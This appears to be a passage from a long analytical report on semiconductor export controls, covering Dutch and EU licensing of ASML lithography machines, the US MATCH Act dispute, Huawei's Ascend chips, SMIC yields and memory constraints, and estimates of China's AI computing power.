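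The Dutch government still allowed some of the machines to be exported to China that year. Around January 1, 2024, it partly revoked a license for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) allows the minister to withdraw a license for foreign and security policy reasons, even if the exporter has met every condition. A Chinese factory with an approved order therefore can't be sure of getting its machine until the machine ships.

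In October 2023 the United States restricted shipments of some less advanced immersion machines to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed American permission to send its Dutch-made NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i there. On September 7, 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own license for these two models, and ASML could apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). ASML called this a technical change.

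The American rule applied only to certain factories, while the Dutch one applies to every export outside the EU. The Netherlands also regained the power to decide on each sale. The Dutch government expected the change to produce nine license applications at first and then about five a year. The number of applications is a poor guide to the number of machines, because one license can cover several machines and customers.

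In January 2025 the minister for foreign trade, Reinette Klever, announced another extension from April 1. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), it covered a very limited number of technologies, including equipment for measuring and inspecting chips during production. The list as the government reissued it that November, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), has several entries that the September 2024 list lacked:

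- machines that find defects of 21 nanometers or smaller on patterned wafers
- some machines that measure overlay to within half a nanometer
- software that optimizes the masks for DUV lithography
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled DUV machine by at least 1%
- several more kinds of deposition and cleaning tools.

Many of these products help factories that rely on repeated exposure. Better measurement lets engineers correct small alignment errors, and an upgrade that lets a machine process more wafers partly makes up for the time the extra exposures take.

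Japan has a parallel system that has required export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. It covers lithography machines that Nikon and Canon export to China. Without these controls, a Chinese factory that ASML had to turn away could have ordered an immersion machine from Nikon.

### AI chips on the EU list

The Dutch equipment list does not cover AI chips, but the EU's common list has covered them since November 15, 2025. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the EU list covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) gives the entry's number as 3A501.a.16. The Netherlands had already required licenses for such chips under a matching entry, 3A901.a.16, in a separate Dutch order that the government repealed when the EU list changed.

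The EU's November 2026 update, Regulation 2026/2288, added chips designed for data centers that have a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Computers and circuit boards that contain the listed chips also need a license.

| Chip | TPP | EU list from November 2025 | EU list from November 2026 | US entry 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
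| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 5,300 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The EU's limits are now close to the American ones for data center chips but looser for gaming cards, which need no EU license until they reach a TPP of 6,000.

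A dealer sending an H100 from Rotterdam to Shanghai thus needs a license under EU law as well as American permission. According to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), the EU rules apply when goods leave or pass through the EU, or when an EU broker arranges their delivery to a country outside it. A chip that a Chinese company rents in a Frankfurt data center does not leave the EU, so this entry does little to restrict remote access.

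The EU used to add items to its export control list mainly after international groups had agreed on them. The most relevant group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, and Russia reportedly blocked new controls there. In May 2025, EU member states agreed among themselves to adopt the blocked controls, and the European Commission put the items in a new "500 series" of EU-only entries.

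Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less also moved from the Dutch list to the EU list in November 2025, while those above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometers stayed on the Dutch list. The change made little difference to ASML because Dutch customs converted its existing licenses. But the Dutch government can no longer lift on its own the control on ASML's best DUV machines, such as the NXT:2000i, though it could still drop the NXT:1980i from its national list.

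### ASML's sales to China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales differ partly because some count only machines and others include services.

| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Equipment sales |
| 2024 | 40% | Equipment sales |
| 2025 | 33% | Reported as revenue, but probably equipment sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total net sales |
| January to September 2026 | 19% | Total revenue |
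| 2026, ASML's forecast | About 20% | Total net sales |

The 29.1% figure comes from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) gives the 33% figure and applies it to ASML's whole 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. Both can be right if the 33% refers only to machines. *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that machines bring in about 75% of ASML's revenue and services about 25%.

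ASML sold about €24.5 billion of machines in 2025. If a third of those sales were to China, they came to €8.1 billion. ASML's total sales to China were €9.5 billion, or 29.1% of net sales. The remaining €1.4 billion would be services for Chinese customers, about 17% of ASML's service revenue. That is close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited for ASML's service revenue in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The 29.1% is the better measure of ASML's overall dependence on China.

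Most of the drop in China's share to 20% in 2026 comes from growth elsewhere. ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion this year, according to another article titled *ASML Aktie* (2026). A fifth of that would be about €8.9 billion, only 6% less than ASML's China revenue in 2025.

### Stockpiles and servicing

Chinese chipmakers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 of these machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take years to limit them fully.

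The machines still need maintenance from ASML's engineers, who calibrate them, replace worn parts and update their software. Repeated exposure makes this more important, because it uses the machines more heavily and small errors add up from one exposure to the next. In the yield example, if a lack of maintenance raises the loss at each exposure from 1% to 1.5%, the yield falls from 82% to 74% with 20 exposures and from 45% to 30% with 80. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's help.

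Dutch rules already cover part of the servicing work, because the control list includes specially designed components for controlled machines and the software and technology needed to use them. The government can therefore limit parts and updates for an NXT:1980i in China, but it decides case by case and has not stopped servicing altogether.

Nobody knows how well Chinese companies would cope without ASML's servicing. According to a pseudonymous lithography expert quoted by Hindustan Times, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build lithography machines. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. That would be a serious loss for ASML, but dismantling a machine also takes it out of production, and knowing how a lens works is not enough to make one. A servicing ban would probably reduce Chinese chip output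 for the first few years, but its later effects are much harder to predict.

### The MATCH Act

American controls on chipmaking equipment have changed little since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to force changes.

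Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the text as introduced in the House, US officials would have to ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt two kinds of controls:

- **By country.** Licenses for covered equipment would be subject to a policy of denial for all of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The covered equipment includes every DUV immersion machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics".
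- **By factory.** Suppliers would need a license, again with a policy of denial, to send almost any tool or part to factories that make advanced chips or have ties to companies such as SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC. The same would apply to servicing, including remote troubleshooting and training.

The bill would give allies 150 days to comply, and officials could extend this once by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would impose the controls itself on equipment from any country that had not adopted them. It would claim jurisdiction over foreign machines with any American content, or with chips it presumes were made using American technology. If President Trump signed the bill on December 31, the deadline would be May 30, 2027, or August 28 with the full extension.

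The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean memory makers. The House version would expire after five years.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is somewhat gentler toward allies. Before imposing American controls, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm US security. The bill also describes an agreement that offers allies positive incentives as the best route to common controls. A Chinese tool would count as equal to a Western one only if chipmakers outside China were indifferent between the two, or preferred the Chinese one, for mass production.

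The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 in April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the committee left the restrictions on immersion machines unchanged, though it had eased the provisions on some etching equipment. The article argues that the most important change is that power would move from the executive branch to Congress. BIS can currently tighten or relax equipment controls as it sees fit, but the bill would require it to act by a fixed date, even during trade talks.

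### The arguments for and against

The bill's sponsors say Chinese companies avoid American controls by buying comparable machines from allied countries, which also puts American toolmakers at a disadvantage. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV lithography the easiest place to restrict China's AI industry, IO+ reports. This is plausible because few companies make the machines, China can't yet replace them in large numbers, and a factory needs them for every advanced wafer. AI chips are much harder to control because they are small, numerous and easy to rent.

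ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, answers that Beijing will build its own industry anyway and eventually push ASML out of the market. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That growth took place under partial controls, so it doesn't show what a full ban would add. Dassen is probably right that a ban would help Chinese lithography companies, because it would give them customers with no other supplier. It is unclear whether they could then catch up quickly enough to matter, since they would be starting from only five machines a year.

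Critics also object to the bill's breadth. The same immersion machine can make 28-nanometer chips for cars, using few extra exposures, or AI processors, using many. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips and could not expand that production without new machines. The Dutch practice of judging each customer separately avoids much of this damage, but it relies on factories using the machines as they promised. The bill's backers have good reason to doubt that they will, because many DUV machines already produce advanced chips. A narrower bill could have banned sales only to the named companies, although those companies might then order through shell companies.

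The Dutch government objects mainly to the American claim of authority over a Dutch company. It calls a US bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma. The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop the bill.

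Sjoerdsma has complained that Washington lets very advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies to sell less. This is a fair criticism of the Trump administration, which approved the H200 sales, but less fair as a criticism of Congress, because the same defense bill would ban the sale of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The machines are also a longer-lasting concern than the chips, since one machine can print wafers for many years.

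JPMorgan's analysts expect the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%. According to IO+, Dassen put the cost of a full servicing ban at 14% to 15% of ASML's revenue. That probably includes lost machine sales, since the figures for 2025 imply that Chinese service work brought in only about 4% of revenue. ASML says it won't be able to meet all of its customers' demand in 2027 and 2028, so other buyers might take some of the machines that China could no longer buy, which would reduce the loss.

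Observers expect Beijing to retaliate if the bill becomes law, perhaps by restricting exports of raw materials to Europe and the United States. Sjoerdsma, who has discussed the matter with Chinese officials, sees no sign of this and says they regard the bill as an American issue. ASML might still break Chinese law if it stopped servicing a Chinese factory on American orders. Under decrees that China adopted this year, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

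### The compromise and the Dutch refusal

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put the MATCH Act in the annual defense bill, with one provision softened. Eastland reports that ASML and other companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, but the law would not ban such work outright. Because Chinese factories have stockpiled machines, this change weakens the part of the bill that could have affected them soonest. Its effect depends on BIS, which could approve most requests or refuse nearly all of them.

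The Netherlands rejected the compromise on December 4. Sjoerdsma said the government still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to resist its application if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who has called the plan extremely unwise, intends to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Congress is expected to vote around then.

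## China's own AI chips

Chinese factories use some of their ASML machines to make Chinese-designed AI chips. Huawei is the largest designer of these chips. In July 2026, 15 Chinese companies were competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometer-class capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

### The Ascend line and its rivals

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Its main product in 2025 was the 910C, which has two processor dies in one package. In 2026 it introduced the Ascend 950 in two versions that share a processor. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce in China. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the specifications and a purported photograph that the memory is a cheaper, slower type.

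Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts, a mostly arithmetic task, while the 950DT's faster memory helps it generate answers.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | up to 1,400 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 | No firm figure |
| Ascend 950PR, as sold | 6,240 | 1,400 | about 600 |
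| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | No firm figure |

All three Ascends exceed the US limit of 4,800 TPP, so Huawei can offer Chinese data centers more processing speed per chip than Nvidia can without a license. But the 950DT has half the TPP of the H200 and about a seventh of the B300's.

Huawei says the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20 in 4-bit arithmetic, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026). The 950PR's TPP is 2.6 times the H20's, but the H20 reads its memory almost three times as fast. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, one user would get at most 20 tokens a second from a 950PR and 57 from an H20 or a 950DT.

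The 950DT has a lower TPP than the older 910C, yet Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. This is probably because the 950 supports FP8, an 8-bit number format that speeds up newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes the 950PR as the only Chinese-made AI processor that supported FP8 at the time. A 910C has to run these models in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 750 trillion operations a second, while a 950DT does 1,000 trillion in FP8.

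Huawei also shrank the processor from two dies of about 665 square millimeters each to two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working dies from SMIC.

Huawei's rivals include Cambricon, a Beijing company that specializes in AI chips, and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, which can install the chips in their own clouds. DeepSeek is also designing an inference chip, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. These companies compete with Huawei for Chinese factory capacity and memory as well as for customers.

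### Connecting many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical cables between the racks. The CloudMatrix has a combined TPP of about 4.6 million, compared with 2.6 million for a rack of 72 B200s.

The drawback is that Huawei's system uses more electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that about 113,000 Ascend chips at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, draw 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each including their share of the servers and network. At that rate a CloudMatrix draws about 580 kilowatts. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same energy, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. On that estimate, a 72-chip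 Nvidia rack would draw about 130 kilowatts, so the Huawei system would need about 4.5 times the electricity for 1.8 times the computing power.

Chinese operators can afford the extra electricity. Data centers pay about 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab, another Inner Mongolian center for the industry, and about 0.80 yuan in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. At the Ulanqab price, running enough Ascends to match one H100 for a year costs about 6,600 yuan ($1,000). Nvidia's newest hardware would save about $600 of that, a small amount compared with the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes a single 950DT costs.

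Larger systems are harder to use well. Huawei's next product, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, too many for every chip to reach every other at full speed. Huawei groups them in racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data moving between distant chips shares links that can become congested. The one terabyte a second per chip that Huawei advertises is the speed at which a chip can send data into the network, and the speed between any two chips isn't guaranteed to match it. Good software can keep most traffic among nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks such systems could make up for some of the chips' weakness but sees too little evidence from real workloads to assume they make up for all of it.

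Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from its 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, these systems would contain about 40% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

### The Horinger estimate

Huawei does not have to report how much computing power it operates, so Epoch AI estimated it for its Horinger data center from satellite images, using a method explained in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The researchers measured the cooling units on and around each building and calculated how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so this gives the power the servers could draw. They left out one zone with few cooling towers because AI servers need far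 more cooling than ordinary ones.

Four buildings remained, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred, colored fan blades in the images showed that cooling fans were running at three of them. Epoch AI assumed that servers filled about 76% of the capacity, the reported rate for the area. This gives 170 megawatts for those three buildings. It then assigned chips to them according to what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened.

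The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s by processing speed, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The power estimate is fairly solid, because the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts) point to a similar size. The number of chips is less certain, since satellite images don't show what is inside the servers. BIS approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia H200s to Alibaba alone, which is nearly as much computing power as Huawei's three buildings hold.

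Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that capacity will grow gradually, reaching 104,000 H100 equivalents once the fourth building opens in late December and 141,000 in early 2028, after another building fills with 950DT chips.

### Factory capacity and yield at SMIC

Published figures for China's advanced chip output vary with the processes they include. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, citing Nikkei Asia, puts output of the most advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware gives 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026, but that figure includes processes as old as 22 nanometers.

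Many of the chips on those wafers don't work. Morgan Stanley estimated SMIC's 7-nanometer yield at about 30% in 2025. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that CNAS put it at 26% in September 2026, compared with 90% at TSMC. Repeated exposure on older lithography machines lowers the yield, as the previous section explained.

A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. If 26% of them work, one wafer supplies enough dies for about 18 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take nearly 60,000 wafers, or 5,000 a month, about a quarter of the lowest capacity estimate.

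SMIC could therefore make more Ascends if it gave Huawei more wafers, but phone processors and other AI chips use the same production lines. SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that phone processors made better business sense because they are smaller and have better yields.

A second producer, Huali, is starting up. It is part of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, and planned to make a few thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to the Reuters report *China's Hua Hong readies 7 nm AI chip* in Hindustan Times. Biren, a Chinese designer that lost access to TSMC in 2023, is using the line to make prototypes. Reuters could not find out how efficient the process is or who supplied the equipment.

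### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

For its forecast of Huawei's 2026 output, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could supply:

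| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from the stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches the number that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Their combined processing speed equals that of 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output. Within Epoch AI's ranges, the share is at most 6%. The estimate uses the 950PR's announced speed, and using the lower speed of the version on sale would reduce the total by about 80,000 H100 equivalents.

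Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would have Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects CXMT to more than triple its HBM capacity in the two years to the end of 2028. Even so, it estimates that Huawei would produce about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it can get at home, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

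Huawei does somewhat better by memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. If it used only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's by that measure.

These forecasts depend on assumptions about yields and CXMT's expansion, and Chinese factories have surprised analysts before. But if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's 2028 output would be more than 20 times Huawei's, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

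### Dies from TSMC

Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make, because much of it contained foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei obtained the TSMC dies through intermediaries (see the first section).

SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC made 2.9 million of these dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs, according to Cottier and Bye. Those chips contain about 2.4 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have supplied all of them. SMIC made some of the dies, but nobody outside the companies knows what proportion.

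Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, by SemiAnalysis' count. Much of that growth may have come from using up a stockpile. The Ascend 950 will be a better test of China's domestic industry because it depends far more on SMIC.

### Software

Developers program Ascend chips with Huawei's CANN tools, which are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascends, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, although the 910C's TPP is five times as high. If that is right, estimates in H100 equivalents, including the one for Horinger, greatly overstate what Ascends can do in training.

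Training on Ascends has since improved. In August 2026 Huawei released a 505-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely on 910Bs, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Huawei chips were also used in training DeepSeek's V4, though Quartz (2026) reports that the proportion is unknown.

The best evidence so far is about inference. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT and said the chips were already handling large-scale user traffic. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds and each user received 138 tokens a second, according to ITHome's *国产算力换挡提速*.

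DeepSeek also gave figures for a rival chip that it did not name, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. The rival's median wait was 205 milliseconds, and the Ascend earned only about 37% as much per chip each hour at the same prices. The rival is probably a Blackwell, the only Nvidia generation that the software supports. A 950DT has about 15% of the B300's TPP and half its memory bandwidth, so 37% is a good result for Huawei and suggests that the software uses the hardware well.

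Whether Ascends are cheaper to run is unclear, because DeepSeek did not disclose what it pays for chips, energy and maintenance. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the Nvidia chip would earn more per dollar. But Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300 without a US license, and scarcity has roughly tripled the price of H200 servers in China.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference rather than training, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The schedule depends on Huawei's production.

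### Beijing's purchasing rules

The Chinese government pushes companies toward domestic chips. According to two Reuters sources cited by Heffernan, regulators have told new data center projects that receive any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Data centers that choose Chinese chips can get tax breaks and cheaper electricity and water, according to Világgazdaság. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the H20 and limited imports of the H200.

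VnEconomy reports that the state will also coordinate the allocation of new factory output, with the largest share going to Huawei, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Moore Threads and others.

Beijing encourages companies to buy Chinese chips, so some of the demand for them would exist without US controls. Beijing continued to do this when Washington eased its rules on Nvidia sales.

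### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Huawei's recent sales seem to support this argument. The company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

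China had been trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second fund of about 204 billion in 2019. Its 2015 plan, "Made in China 2025", set targets for self-sufficiency in core components. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019. By mid-2022, SMIC was already selling a simple 7-nanometer chip for Bitcoin mining.

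These dates don't fully settle the question, because Washington restricted Huawei in 2019 and cut off its supply from TSMC in 2020, and some of the spending was a response to those measures. State support also grew after 2022. A third fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, about as much as the first two together. The controls probably made Beijing more determined, but it would almost certainly have continued the policy without them.

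The stronger version of the critics' claim is that losing Nvidia gave Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise have lacked. For that to raise output, the suppliers must have had spare capacity, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they did not:

- Tom's Hardware reports that prices for the 950PR rose about 20% and that Huawei's target of 750,000 units would fall short of demand.
- Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.
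- DeepSeek said in April that it would cut the price of V4-Pro once Huawei had scaled up production of the 950, according to Fortune (2026).

Extra demand can't raise chip output while factories lack memory and working dies, a shortage caused partly by US controls on machines and memory. The 950DT, which depends far more on Chinese production, has a lower TPP than the 910C, which used dies from TSMC. Without the controls, Huawei could probably have kept ordering from TSMC and Samsung and would now be selling better chips in larger numbers. The critics' argument therefore applies to the controls on Nvidia's sales, but the controls on Huawei's own suppliers have held Huawei back.

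By Epoch AI's figures, all of Huawei's 2026 chips together have almost 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output, and the Ascends with Chinese-made HBM have about 0.5%. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstates the case when it says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which is true only if one counts just the Ascends with Chinese-made HBM.

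The critics have a better case on software. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4, and it has published tools that other companies can use to move to Ascends. Developers who could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted would have had much less reason to do this work. Each large customer also exposes faults that Huawei can fix, so the tools should improve faster than they otherwise would have. Epoch AI still expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, at least for the next few years.

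Higher prices and guaranteed customers also give Huawei, SMIC and CXMT more money and more reason to expand, though new factories take years to build. Epoch AI expects the shortage of Chinese HBM to ease considerably by 2028. If it does, the customers and software Huawei has gained since 2022 will allow the company to sell many more chips, and the controls on Nvidia may then help Huawei more than they do now.

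## What the controls have changed, as measured

Huawei makes only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, yet Chinese developers' models trail American ones by only months. The developers must be getting chips in other ways, doing more with fewer chips, or learning from American models. The controls slow access if Chinese companies end up with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, or get it later, but only redirect access if the companies get about as much from other products, sellers or countries.

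### Shares of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses chipmakers' accounts and analysts' estimates to work out which companies own the world's AI chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and their share had fallen over time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

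The second count uses customs records and production data to work out which countries the chips went to. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records can also reveal some smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

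Neither count shows who uses rented chips. If ByteDance rents a B200 in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chip is American in the first count and Malaysian in the second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that it tracks ownership, not use. For China, the Federal Reserve's (2026) data on large AI clusters, which run to July 2025, include only verified systems, so the Chinese figures are lower bounds.

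The think tank IFP tried to count all the computing power that Chinese companies can use. It estimated in 2026 that they had the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and would have 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of that from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. IFP made this forecast before the November rule on remote access. It also estimated the American advantage in computing power for training at about 16 to 1, more than twice the ratio in the customs data.

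China's computing power has grown quickly while its share has shrunk, as one would expect if the controls slowed access without stopping it. But American companies multiplied their spending over the same years, which would have reduced China's share even without controls.

### China's supply, channel by channel

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in April 2026, is the most detailed public breakdown of China's AI compute. It counts the chips that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented, and converts them to H100 equivalents by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The table adds up the low, middle and high figures for each channel. Its last two rows compare the totals with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide and give the combined share of smuggling and renting.

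| Channel | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **1,749,000** | **2,845,000** | **4,815,000** |
| Share of the world total | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| Smuggled or rented, as a share of China's total | 45% | 52% | 65% |

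China bought only about 63,000 H100 equivalents of the legal imports before the controls began, almost all of them as A100s. The other 400,000 are reduced-capability chips: 224,000 from H20s, 116,000 from H800s, 38,000 from A800s and 22,000 from AMD's MI308s. Licensed H200s had not arrived by April and are not in the table.

The low and high columns assume that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. ChinaTalk's published range, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, comes from adding up the lows and highs in the same way, although the article presents it as a 90% range. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4 million.

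Counting China's chips by processing speed greatly understates how much access the reduced-capability chips preserved, because it doesn't reflect how useful chips are for different jobs. The 1.5 million H20s provide only 8% of China's total processing speed, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.8 million H100s. They were probably China's largest single source of capacity for answering users' questions.

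The row for Chinese-designed chips also includes some redirected access to foreign manufacturing. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the row's 904,000 H100 equivalents, and TSMC unknowingly made enough dies to supply all of the Huawei chips counted here, so China's own factories contributed less than the row's total.

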